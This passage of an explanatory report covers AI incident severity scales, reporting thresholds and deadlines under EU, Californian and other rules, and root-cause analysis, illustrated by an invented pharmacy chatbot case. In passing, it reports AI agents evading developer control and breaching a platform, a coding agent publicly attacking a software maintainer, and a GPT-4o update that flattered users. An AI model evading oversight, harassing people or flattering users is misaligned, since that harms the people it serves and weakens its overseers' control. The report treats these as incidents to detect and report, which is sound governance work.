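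| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands or millions | Data on more than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Complete abolition of rights | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

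The scale covers everything from a bruise to human extinction in five levels, so each level is very broad. One death and 99 deaths are both level 3. The forty drowsy customers are level 1, "negligible", although the pharmacy has good reason to treat its incident as red or orange. There is also a gap between levels, because a loss of $50 billion is too large for level 4 and too small for level 5. These problems matter little to experts forecasting the effects of AI on the world, but a company that used the scale for its own incidents would rate almost all of them level 1.

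MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level when several kinds of harm are possible. That assumes level 3 means roughly the same in every column. Mylius (2025) describes an early use of the scale in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, where the levels are only meant to rank harms within one category. Taking the highest level across columns therefore, in effect, treats a leak of 900,000 people's data as equal to dozens of deaths.

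Mylius built a tool that uses a language model to rate every incident in the AI Incident Database. The model is given only structured facts about the harm, because commentary in the original news reports had made its ratings less accurate. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents still got a rating one or two levels away from a human's, with more disagreement in the verbal categories than in the numerical ones. On the five-level scale, two levels separate severe injuries from mass casualties. The current version, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, reports that it agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is a respectable result, although two experts often disagree.

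The tracker now has 13 categories. The new ones are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know and believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. It still rates one incident at a time, and MIT says it misses diffuse harms that build up over many events.

An older scale on the AI Incident Database, by contrast, gives a near miss the same level as the accident it nearly became. "Moderate" means that people were injured "or nearly injured", and the higher levels also include near misses. This suits a safety researcher, since the fault was equally dangerous either way, but a reader who counts "severe" incidents may be counting events in which nobody was hurt. Recording two levels would be better, one for the harm that happened and one for the harm that could have happened.

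### Where the law draws the line

Laws need only one threshold, between incidents that an organisation must report and those it need not. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* tries to define which incidents involving high-risk systems count as "serious". Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft, so the details may change.

The Commission draws on medical device guidance to define serious harm to health. Such harm can include a life-threatening illness, a hospital stay, a chronic disease, a psychological illness that stops someone from managing daily life, or "temporary or permanent impairment" of a body function. Drowsiness is a temporary impairment of a body function, so if the pharmacy's chatbot were a high-risk system, the pharmacy's lawyers could not quickly rule out serious harm to the forty drowsy customers.

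A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples of irreversible damage include lost civil registries that nobody can reconstruct and a power substation that takes years to replace. A three-day power cut could endanger lives and still not meet this standard if the grid recovered fully. The draft's examples of reportable rights infringements include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender and a credit scoring system that excludes certain neighbourhoods. The Commission chose this narrow reading because it does not want authorities to receive a stream of reports that require no action.

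The strangest test is the one for property, where damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. A destroyed €200 phone therefore qualifies, but €2 million of damage to a building that cost €50 million does not, because it is only 4% of the price. According to a footnote, monetary value should generally count in judging seriousness. That might make the building damage serious, but it is hard to reconcile with the 5% threshold.

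California's SB 53 sets the best-known numerical threshold. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. Two of the act's four triggers, harm from a catastrophic risk and model deception that shows such a risk has materially increased, depend on this definition. The other two, theft of the weights and loss of control, require only one death or bodily injury.

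Pairing 50 people with $1 billion is a value judgement, and others have judged differently. On the MIT scale, 51 deaths are level 3, the same as losses of up to $100 million, while a $1 billion loss is level 4.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer incidents. Under DORA, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets much more detailed thresholds for 20 types of firm.

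| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | Over 10% of the service's clients, or over 100,000; over 30% of financial counterparts; over 10% of daily transactions by number or value; or any client important to the firm's business aims or the market |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, trouble meeting regulatory requirements, or a damaging loss of clients |
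| Duration | Over 24 hours, or over 2 hours' downtime of a service that supports critical functions |
| Geography | Effects in two or more member states |
| Data | Loss or corruption of data that harms the business or its compliance |
| Cost | Over €100,000, or likely to exceed it |

An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets at least two of these thresholds. If hackers have broken into the firm's systems and could cause data losses, that is enough without a second threshold. Firms may estimate figures they do not have, and some thresholds count likely effects, such as a probable loss of clients, as well as actual ones. The separate test for cyber threats, which have not yet done any harm, requires a high probability that they will materialise.

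The percentage thresholds mainly affect small firms, and the figure of 100,000 clients mainly affects large ones. The combination can be surprisingly strict. Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes the wrong overdraft fee to 4,000 customers over sixteen days, and several complain. The duration and the complaints each meet a threshold, so if the overdraft service counts as critical, the bank has a major incident even if it cost almost nothing. The pharmacy's incident involved the same number of conversations and people became ill, yet the pharmacy might not have to report it to any authority under the AI Act.

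Under DORA, incidents that are minor individually also count as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, happen at least twice in six months and together meet the test. All but the smallest firms must check for such series every month. Firms can report a whole series together using the European Commission's reporting template.

### When the facts change

Severity levels are based on the evidence available at the time, which is poor in the first hours. Laws allow for this to different degrees. Under the EU's draft guidance, a provider should send an initial report even if it does not yet know whether a disruption is irreversible. In California, a developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report" but does not have to, so the state could be left with only the initial assessment. Under DORA, a monthly review can reclassify two closed, minor incidents as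 one major incident months later.

An incident report should therefore show every level the incident has had, when it changed, who changed it and why. For the pharmacy:

> At 14:05 on 20 May, the duty engineer set the severity to orange because two customers were drowsy after a wrong dose. At 16:30 that day, the chief pharmacist raised it to red because revision 41 might affect every leaflet, including the one for paracetamol. The chief pharmacist lowered it to orange on 5 June, after tests of the other leaflets found no more wrong doses.

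If the pharmacy overwrote the first two entries, the final report would show an orange incident with no record of why many people had responded as if it were red. Its regulator would also not be able to see what the pharmacy believed when it decided whom to tell.

The pharmacy switched off medicines questions at 14:10 on 20 May, which made the incident less urgent but no less severe. Neither switching off the feature nor good luck is a good reason to lower a level. If the paracetamol leaflet had also been wrong but nobody had asked about it, the actual harm would be unchanged and the potential harm would still be a 4. Anyone should be able to raise a level easily, but lowering one should require evidence and a second person's agreement, because a lower level usually means less work for whoever lowers it.

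### Ten incidents on a flowchart

Gomez and colleagues, most of them at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, studied when a country should involve others in an AI incident. They began with 27 possible dimensions, drawn from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as health, nuclear safety and finance. They kept those that were relevant to the decision, had some precedent, and could be used with the information people have during an incident. They dropped intent because responders rarely know it early on. International health rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

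The eight criteria that remain form a decision tree:

1. Did an AI system contribute to the incident, and how sure is the assessor?
2. Is the incident in a field outside the scheme, such as military use?
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation? These include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a system that has evaded its developer's control.
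4. Does it belong to a pattern of related events that someone should assess together?
5. How severe is the harm, by category, on a five-level scale?
6. Is it spreading across borders in a way that no country can contain alone?
7. Could it leave irreversible harm beyond the country where it began?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries share?

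The decision tree has three possible outcomes: escalation, which mobilises other governments; an alert, which gives them information or support; or no action. The team applied the tree to ten documented incidents, then varied details such as the number of countries involved to see when the outcome changed.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
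| Thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate |
| Chatbot users at several companies showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, with reports of deaths | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news on copies of real news sites | Escalate |
| The Russian-linked Pravda network planted propaganda where AI developers would collect training data | Escalate |
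| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | No action |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | No action |
| OpenAI allegedly did not tell the authorities about violent conversations before a school shooting | No action |

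The team escalated five incidents, issued alerts for two and discarded three. It discarded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, the targeting systems because they were military, and the school shooting because the AI had provided a chance to detect the danger but had not contributed to it. Another assessor might disagree about the shooting, since other developers could learn from a developer's failure to act on its own warnings.

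Gomez and colleagues used the exercise and a comparison with existing laws to identify three design patterns that cause regulators to miss incidents. A shorter workshop version added a fourth.

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer can see that someone has stolen its weights but cannot see what the thief does with them. By the time anyone confirms an injury, it may be too late to step in.
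- **Judging incidents one at a time.** Manipulation and psychological harm may only become visible as a pattern.
- **Thresholds that nobody can test quickly.** An engineer cannot establish in an afternoon whether a system has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".
- **Rules written for events.** Some harms are standing conditions, with no moment at which they began.

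The criticism about confirmed harm is stronger than the team suggests. They cite SB 53's whistleblower definition, but the narrower reporting definition covers even fewer thefts of model weights.

The exercise provides only suggestive evidence. It covered just ten incidents, and the two Russian campaigns are not fully separate because they share an entry in the AI Incident Database. The tree's designers also applied it themselves, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that others might have judged some steps differently. As a next check, they propose exercises with a wider range of participants.

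### Three hard cases

At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, a rate of roughly 160,000 a day. Each image had its own user and often its own victim, and the users were not working together. Someone assessing one image would find a serious wrong to one person, but no reason to call another government. California's definition would not cover the images, individually or together, because nobody died or suffered bodily injury. Even together, the images did not reach level 4 in any category of harm. The case met the severity test only because the team had first grouped the images as the product of one feature.

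This case is fairly easy to group because it involves one company, one feature and a short period. But the severity scale had no way to reflect that many of the victims were children. Gomez and colleagues propose a "vulnerability modifier" that would raise the level when an incident affects people who need more protection. Developers already estimate users' ages, so some of the data exist, but a user's age doesn't show how old the person in a picture is.

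The psychological harm case is harder, and its main number is unreliable. Gomez and colleagues write that OpenAI disclosed about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives percentages but no headcount. It estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* applied the first percentage to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had announced that month, and got 560,000. So the half million covers only psychosis and mania. The same calculation gives 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some users are in both groups, so the total could be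 from 1.2 million to about 1.8 million.

On that reading the paper's number is too low, but it may be far too high as a measure of harm. OpenAI counted possible signs of distress, which can have causes other than ChatGPT. The post doesn't show how many users ChatGPT made worse, helped or left unchanged. OpenAI also accepts some false alarms to find more of the real cases. For example, if a condition affects one user in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time, then among a million users the test finds 99 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flags about 10,000 other people.

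The reported deaths and hospital stays are individual events that someone could investigate, and a single death meets the EU's definition of a serious incident if the AI system led to it. An assessor cannot use the percentages to set a severity level until someone estimates what they would be without the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues escalated the case after grouping reports from several providers, and here too no single category of harm had reached level 4. The deaths alone might justify that decision, but the half million figure should count for very little in it.

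Moltbook was the near miss. Researchers needed less than three minutes to reach about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens, the digital keys that let one program act through another. The damage was slight because the people who found the hole were researchers. A scale that counts only actual harm would put the incident near the bottom, while the older scale on the AI Incident Database would rate it as if criminals had found the hole first. The decision tree classifies it as an alert, which seems about right because other platforms for agents could check their own databases that day and no government had to mobilise.

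The ricin plot might also have been a near miss. If a developer's logs had shown a model giving the accused expert-level help, the plot would have met a condition for immediate escalation. The response could therefore have ranged from none to the highest level, depending on records that the police may not have had.

### How many alerts are too many

Each remedy that Gomez and colleagues propose would produce more reports, and an authority that receives too many will start to skim them.

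Clustering means assessing incidents together when they share a cause and fall within a set period. The shared cause can be technical, such as the same model or dataset; a capability, such as persuasive targeting that appears in several models; or a context, such as the same kind of use or the same attacker. Applied loosely, this definition would group almost all incidents, because a few models underlie thousands of products. The pharmacy's wrong doses and a law firm's invented court cases might come from the same model and have nothing else in common. DORA groups incidents only when they have the same apparent root cause and occur within one firm. An AI regulator could start with that rule and also group incidents across companies when their reports point to a specific shared defect. This would require developers to share data in a common format, which they mostly do not do yet.

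Triggers that apply before harm occurs would create few alerts if they were limited to narrow cases such as stolen model weights and help with weapons of mass destruction. A trigger for loss of control could create many more. It would have caught the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face, which California's threshold missed, because the agents had plausibly evaded their developer's control. But the model that filed visa applications was carrying out its task on the wrong website, and careful people could disagree about whether that counts as loss of control. If every test that reaches the live internet sets off an international response, governments will soon stop responding. The trigger needs a further condition, for example that the system acted against an explicit restriction or that its developer could not stop it promptly.

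Tolerance limits are meant for ongoing conditions rather than single events. A regulator would agree on a normal rate for some harm and require a report when the rate jumps, keeps rising or passes a set threshold. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that somebody must first decide on an acceptable baseline and how large a change should count. This is difficult with figures like ChatGPT's. A rise from 0.07% to 0.08% of 800 million users is 80,000 more people, but a small change in how OpenAI detects the signs could produce it with no change in anyone's health. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods develop. A developer could also hide a rise by making its detector less sensitive. Gomez and colleagues accept that tolerance limits have to wait for common categories of harm and continuous monitoring, so they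 are unlikely to be usable soon.

The argument for accepting extra alerts is that a needless one takes an official perhaps half an hour, while a missed theft of weights could matter for years. The argument is much weaker for escalation, which is a good reason to keep the two separate. It also depends on the number of alerts, which can't be estimated from the ten test incidents because the team chose them for being difficult or notable. Someone could find out with little effort by running the eight criteria over every entry that the AI Incident Database received in an ordinary month and counting the alerts.

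## Timelines of detection, mitigation and reporting

Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications in October 2026, about two months after the last one. Readers cannot tell from the dates alone whether Anthropic took months to notice the applications or noticed quickly and took months to publish. They can tell only if the timeline lists the time to detection separately from the time between detection and publication.

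The event timeline runs from onset, when the harm or the behaviour behind it begins, through detection, containment and mitigation to resolution. The reporting timeline runs from awareness, when an organisation knows enough for a legal deadline to start, through the initial report and any follow-ups to the final report. Detection and awareness may coincide, but a branch employee can see a sign of trouble well before head office has established what the company knows.

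### The intervals on the event clock

With times of day added, the pharmacy chain's incident went like this:

| Moment | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 4 May, 09:00 | Revision 41 of the chatbot's instructions went live |
| Detection | 19 May, 11:20 | A pharmacist saw the wrong dose on two customers' phones |
| Containment | 20 May, 14:10 | Staff switched off medicines questions |
| Mitigation | 21 May, 10:00 | The chain wrote to the 2,600 customers it could reach |
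| Initial report | 21 May, 17:00 | The chain sent its first report |
| Resolution | 9 June, 16:00 | Corrected instructions passed 500 tests |

Each interval is a subtraction:

| Interval | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | detection − onset | 15 days 2 h 20 min |
| Time to contain | containment − detection | 1 day 2 h 50 min |
| Time to mitigate | mitigation − detection | 1 day 22 h 40 min |
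| Time to resolve | resolution − detection | 21 days 4 h 40 min |
| Exposure | containment − onset | 16 days 5 h 10 min |
| Time to report | initial report − awareness | depends on the date of awareness |

Exposure is the time to detect plus the time to contain. In this incident, detection accounts for 93% of exposure, so faster engineers would have reduced it very little. The time to contain is also misleading on its own, because 26 hours and 45 minutes of it went by while the news was being passed from a branch to the person who could act on it. The duty engineer set the severity level at 14:05 on 20 May, and staff switched the feature off five minutes later.

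These formulas involve choices that affect the results. Switching the feature off reduced the harm, so strictly speaking it was also a mitigation, and counting it as one would shorten the reported time to mitigate by 20 hours. Measuring everything from onset would add fifteen days to most of the figures. A report should therefore print its formulas next to its results.

The chain ran 500 tests before it declared the incident resolved, because 50 would not have been enough. If the fault still affected one answer in twenty, 50 tests would miss it about 8% of the time.

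### What averages hide

Companies often summarise their incidents as a mean time to detect or a mean time to mitigate. If staff notice nine incidents after one hour each and a tenth after sixteen days, the mean time to detect is about 39 hours, which is not close to the actual time for any of the ten. The median is one hour, which is typical but doesn't reflect the incident that probably did the most harm.

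*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Generative AI incidents took about 70% longer to mitigate on average than incidents in other cloud services, at 1.12 units of time against 0.65. The gap held at every severity level. Microsoft's policy kept the unit secret, so the absolute times are unknown.

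Among the AI incidents, however, the least severe took the longest, because engineers left them until they had time. If a company starts logging more minor incidents, its mean time will therefore rise, even if it deals with serious ones as fast as before. The study also left out incidents that were still active, so the mean excludes some of the slowest cases.

The time to detect has a worse gap because it leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed. If a company improves its monitoring and finds a two-year-old fault, its mean time to detect rises sharply even though its detection has improved. Averages also weight every incident equally, whether it reached 4,000 people or three. A manager would learn much more from the median and the slowest case for each severity level, along with a count of incidents still open.

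### Who notices first

Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents in the Microsoft data, and automated monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, engineers and customers reported only 13.7% of incidents.

Chen and colleagues describe a monitor that raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. Such a monitor would not have detected the pharmacy's problem, because every wrong dose arrived promptly and without an error message, so the software counted it as a success. The study found that users often report this kind of fault, in which the service works but the answer is bad. These faults made up 14.5% of the severe incidents examined in detail.

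Microsoft's monitors were less varied and less reliable for AI services than for other services. There were about 26 different monitors for every 100 AI incidents that monitors detected, compared with 74 for other services, and 11% of AI alarms were false, compared with 3.8%. Incidents that people reported took longer to mitigate, partly because customer complaints lack the link to a troubleshooting guide that automatic alarms often include. Complaints also went to the wrong team somewhat more often.

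The 38.3% figure comes from one company, and the data end in February 2024, when nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Monitoring has probably improved since. Most of the severe incidents were slowdowns and failed deployments, which harm few people in the OECD's sense. The share that people notice first is probably higher for incidents that harm people while the software runs normally. An incident report should include who noticed the problem and how, because a company that learns of most harm from its customers needs a good complaints line at least as much as another monitor.

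### Uncertain starts and late endings

The pharmacy can date its onset to the minute because one change caused the fault, but the employer whose hiring system slowly marked older applicants down can only give a range. Suppose its last clean check was on 1 February, the figures for 1 October were the first to show a gap between older and younger applicants too large to be chance, and an auditor noticed it on 15 January. The fault began between the first two dates, so detection took between 106 and 348 days. The employer should report both numbers. Reporting only the lower one could make detection look three times as fast, and would most benefit employers who check least often.

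Even in the simple case, it is unclear when the incident ended. The chatbot gave its last wrong answer on 20 May, and the chain confirmed its repair on 9 June. But a customer who asked on 20 May and bought a pack of 30 tablets could have kept taking two a day until 3 June. Switching off the chatbot did not help customers who already had the wrong answer and whom the chain could not contact. A report could have three entries instead of a single end date: the last faulty output, the checked repair, and the last known or estimated harm.

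Companies also tend to stop timing an incident once it is mitigated, even if it has not been resolved. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents in the Microsoft study, but engineers mitigated only 7.6% of the incidents by changing the code. More often they rolled back an update, changed a setting or improvised a workaround, which is sensible at the time but may leave the cause in place.

The EU's Code of Practice, as presented in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, counts an incident as "resolved" once the company has adopted measures to rectify the harm "if possible" and to assess and reduce the related risks. The definition rightly covers the victims, but it does not require anyone to check that the measures worked. The Code accepts "best approximations" of the start and end dates.

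### The deadlines

Four sets of rules set a deadline in hours or days for the first report. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, and Commitment 9 of the Code covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary. The legal duty it relates to, in Article 55 of the Act, has applied since August 2025 but requires only a report "without undue delay". California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026), and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027.

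| Rule | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| Article 73 | Any other serious incident | 15 days |
| Code, Commitment 9 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Code, Commitment 9 | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
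| Code, Commitment 9 | Death | 10 days |
| Code, Commitment 9 | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

A "widespread infringement" is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. California's 24-hour disclosure can go to the police or another public safety agency with jurisdiction, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. The 15-day report goes to the Office of Emergency Services.

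Of these, only the Code sets a full timetable for what follows the first report. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The root-cause analysis has no fixed deadline, because the 60 days start only when the company considers the incident resolved. If it never does, it must keep sending updates but never has to submit a final report.

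### When the reporting clock starts

Under Article 73, a provider must report immediately once it "has established a causal link" between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days from awareness of the incident, even if the provider has established neither by then. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

In its draft guidance, the European Commission proposes that a malfunction is causal if the harm, as it occurred, would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. Indirect effects count too, such as a misread scan that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The test is hard to apply to the pharmacy's 40 complaints because some people feel drowsy on the normal dose of cetirizine. The pharmacy could not be sure that the chatbot caused all of them, but it could say that a doubled dose probably caused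 some, and Article 73 requires only a reasonable likelihood.

The trigger has the awkward effect of setting an earlier deadline for providers that investigate faster. A provider that finds the link on day three must report that day, while a slower one can wait until day fifteen. Article 73 requires providers to investigate without delay, but that duty begins after they have reported.

It is also unclear whose awareness counts. The text refers to when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. On one reading, if a hospital learns of an incident, the deadline for the company that built its software runs from that moment. The Commission's draft expects deployers to tell the provider within 24 hours, and if the provider doesn't answer within another 24, the deployer takes on the provider's duties. On that reading, a provider with a two-day deadline could have only one day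 left when it first hears of the incident.

The Code's reporting period starts later, when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. An analysis by the California Assembly describes California's limit as 15 days "of the incident", which would be much stricter. The pharmacy's fault began on 4 May, so a 15-day limit counted from that date would have expired on 19 May, the day the pharmacist noticed the fault.

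### The same incident with two dates of awareness

The pharmacy probably owes none of these reports, but its timeline shows how the deadlines would apply to a company that each law does cover. The obvious date of awareness is 11:20 on 19 May, when the pharmacist knew that two customers were unwell and had seen the chatbot's advice. A lawyer might argue for 11:20 on 21 May, when a search of the website's logs had found about 900 conversations, on the grounds that the company knew only of two complaints until then. The table counts calendar days and ignores any allowance for weekends and holidays.

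| Time limit | Aware on 19 May, 11:20 | Aware on 21 May, 11:20 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20 May, 11:20 | 22 May, 11:20 |
| 2 days | 21 May | 23 May |
| 72 hours | 22 May, 11:20 | 24 May, 11:20 |
| 5 days | 24 May | 26 May |
| 10 days | 29 May | 31 May |
| 15 days | 3 June | 5 June |
| Code's final report, 60 days after resolution | 8 August | 8 August |

The chain sent its initial report at 17:00 on 21 May. Its time to report is 2 days 5 hours 40 minutes if counted from 19 May, which misses a 24-hour deadline by more than a day, but only 5 hours 40 minutes if counted from 21 May, which meets every deadline in the table.

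The earlier date is better, since the pharmacist already knew that people felt ill and what the chatbot had told them. The log search established only how far the problem had spread. But the law leaves room to argue for the later date, and the difference matters more when the deadline is short. Two days is 13% of a 15-day limit, two thirds of a 72-hour limit and twice a 24-hour one. An author should therefore record the time of detection next to the time of awareness and explain any gap between them.

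### What the Digital Omnibus did to Article 73

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which determine what counts as a high-risk system and what its provider must do. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the same scope. The Omnibus did not amend or postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

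Article 73 seems to bind almost nobody in practice yet, because it covers providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Even after the new dates, the amended Article 111(2) generally applies the Act to providers of high-risk systems already on the market, including all those on sale today, only if the design changes significantly after those dates. The conclusion that almost nobody is bound yet is an inference from the wording, and the EU does not appear to have confirmed it. Pinsent Masons, writing before the Omnibus became law, seem to have counted incident reporting among the rules it would delay.

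For older systems, the exemption could last well beyond 2027. Under the Omnibus's recitals, a provider may keep selling new units of an old type and model without further obligations, provided the design stays the same. A recruitment system that first went on sale in November 2027 might therefore never come under Article 73, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers who change their software every few weeks will probably lose the exemption sooner, although they can argue about which changes are significant. Machinery will be covered separately, because the Commission has to write equivalent reporting rules into machinery law by August 2028.

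The Omnibus also changed where some reports go. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already reported to the AI Office. Providers of two groups of high-risk systems now report there too: systems built on a general-purpose model that the same provider or another company in its group developed, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The 2-, 10- and 15-day limits stay the same. Reports on all other high-risk systems still go to the national authority where the incident occurred.

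The rule for companies that built both the model and the system has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. (Cuatrecasas list biometric systems where the Omnibus refers to point 2 of the Act's Annex III, but that point covers critical infrastructure.)

This division could send reports of the same fault to different authorities. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool built on its own model, it would report a serious incident to the AI Office. A recruitment firm that built a similar tool on the same model would report the same fault to a national authority. The new provision requires the AI Office to pass its reports on to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an American company had its representative in Ireland and its system harmed people in Poland, the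 Office would have to inform the Irish authority but would not have to inform the Polish one.

### Speed against accuracy

A short deadline gives an authority an earlier warning but a less accurate report, and the loss of accuracy varies by question. A day after the pharmacist in the invented case noticed the error, the chain could have correctly reported the chatbot's name, the wrong advice and the fact that the feature was still running. That is enough for an authority to warn other pharmacies. But the chain's first count of conversations was too low by a factor of more than four. It had the better figure by 24 May, but even a 15-day deadline would have expired two days before the chief pharmacist finished testing the other leaflets. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in real AI incident reports.

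A 24-hour reporting limit makes more sense if it starts when a person has looked at the evidence and has reason to believe the alarm is real. Starting it at every automatic alarm would do more harm than good. At the rate in the Microsoft data, about one alarm in nine would be false, and staff would be filling in forms when they should be finding the fault.

Staged reports avoid most of the conflict. NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive summarised in the European Commission's draft guidance, requires companies in important sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning is not expected to explain the cause. Article 73 and the Code also allow staged reports, but their deadlines for most incidents are much longer.

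California has the weakest combination of deadline and follow-up rules. Its 15-day deadline is too late for a warning but often too early for developers to explain what happened, and amending the report later is optional. The state's first annual public summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so an incident reported in January 2026 could take almost a year to appear in it.

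## Root-cause analysis of AI failures

The pharmacy's wrong doses began when revision 41 of the chatbot's instructions went live, but the timing alone does not prove that the revision caused them. 18F's *Incident reports*, a guide by a US government software team, tells authors to write the timeline before any deep analysis. It warns that they will be lucky to find a single root cause, and that often a series of mishaps together led to the incident.

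A root cause is a condition whose removal would have prevented the incident, while a contributing factor only made it more likely or worse. A trigger is the event that set the incident off at a particular moment. The trigger for each wrong dose was a customer's question about cetirizine, but blaming the question would be useless because other customers would ask it too.

### The but-for test

Investigators usually identify a root cause by asking whether the harm would have happened without a given condition (the but-for test). The pharmacy chain cannot answer this by removing revision 41 and querying the chatbot once, because the fault is intermittent. The chatbot gave the wrong dose in 31 of 50 tries with the revision in place, so even then a single try had about a 38% chance of giving the right dose.

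The chain has to compare rates instead. Suppose it restores revision 40 and gets no wrong doses in 50 tries. The true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Even at that rate, the newer revision would account for roughly nine tenths of the wrong doses. This is strong evidence that the newer revision is at fault, but it can't show that any particular customer would have got the right answer without it.

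Now suppose the provider admits that it updated the model on 3 May, and lends the chain the old version for testing.

| Wrong doses in 50 tries | Old model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Revision 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Revision 41 | 0 | 31 |

Both changes, the provider's update and the chain's instructions, pass the but-for test, because undoing either would have prevented the incident. Each company can therefore truthfully blame the other's change. If either company wrote the report alone, it would probably name only one cause.

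The but-for test works less well when more causes are present than were necessary to produce the harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI suspected that several training changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the problem in combination. If any two of three such changes were enough, undoing one would leave the problem in place, so the test would identify none of them as a cause. The investigator would then have to test combinations, and ten changes give 1,024 of them. This is especially difficult for training changes because each combination could require training another version of the model.

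Some harms are visible only in aggregate. Suppose the hiring system rejects so many older applicants that only 80 in every 1,000 get an interview, when 100 would have under fair treatment. It may be impossible to identify the 20 who missed out. A report can still state the cause of the gap, but it should not claim that the system caused any particular applicant's rejection.

### Five whys

In the simplest method, the "5 whys", investigators start with the harm and ask why it happened, then ask why of each answer, about five times, until they reach something the organisation can fix. The method needs no training and fits into a short meeting. Card (2016) reports in *The problem with '5 whys'* that the World Health Organization and the English National Health Service both promote it, but that its popularity does not come from any evidence that it works.

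The method has an extra weakness with AI. A 2026 post about AI incidents on the practitioner's blog tianpan.co points out that the chain ends at "the model predicted this output given this input". This is true of every model output, so it can't distinguish the wrong doses from the right ones. An investigator who reaches that answer should go back a step and ask what differed between the good outputs and the bad ones.

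### Fault trees

A fault tree can show several causes of the same harm. The analyst puts the harm at the top, asks what could have produced it, and repeats the question for each answer. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommends this top-down method for AI systems in *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*. Branches meet at gates. An AND gate means every condition below it is necessary, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

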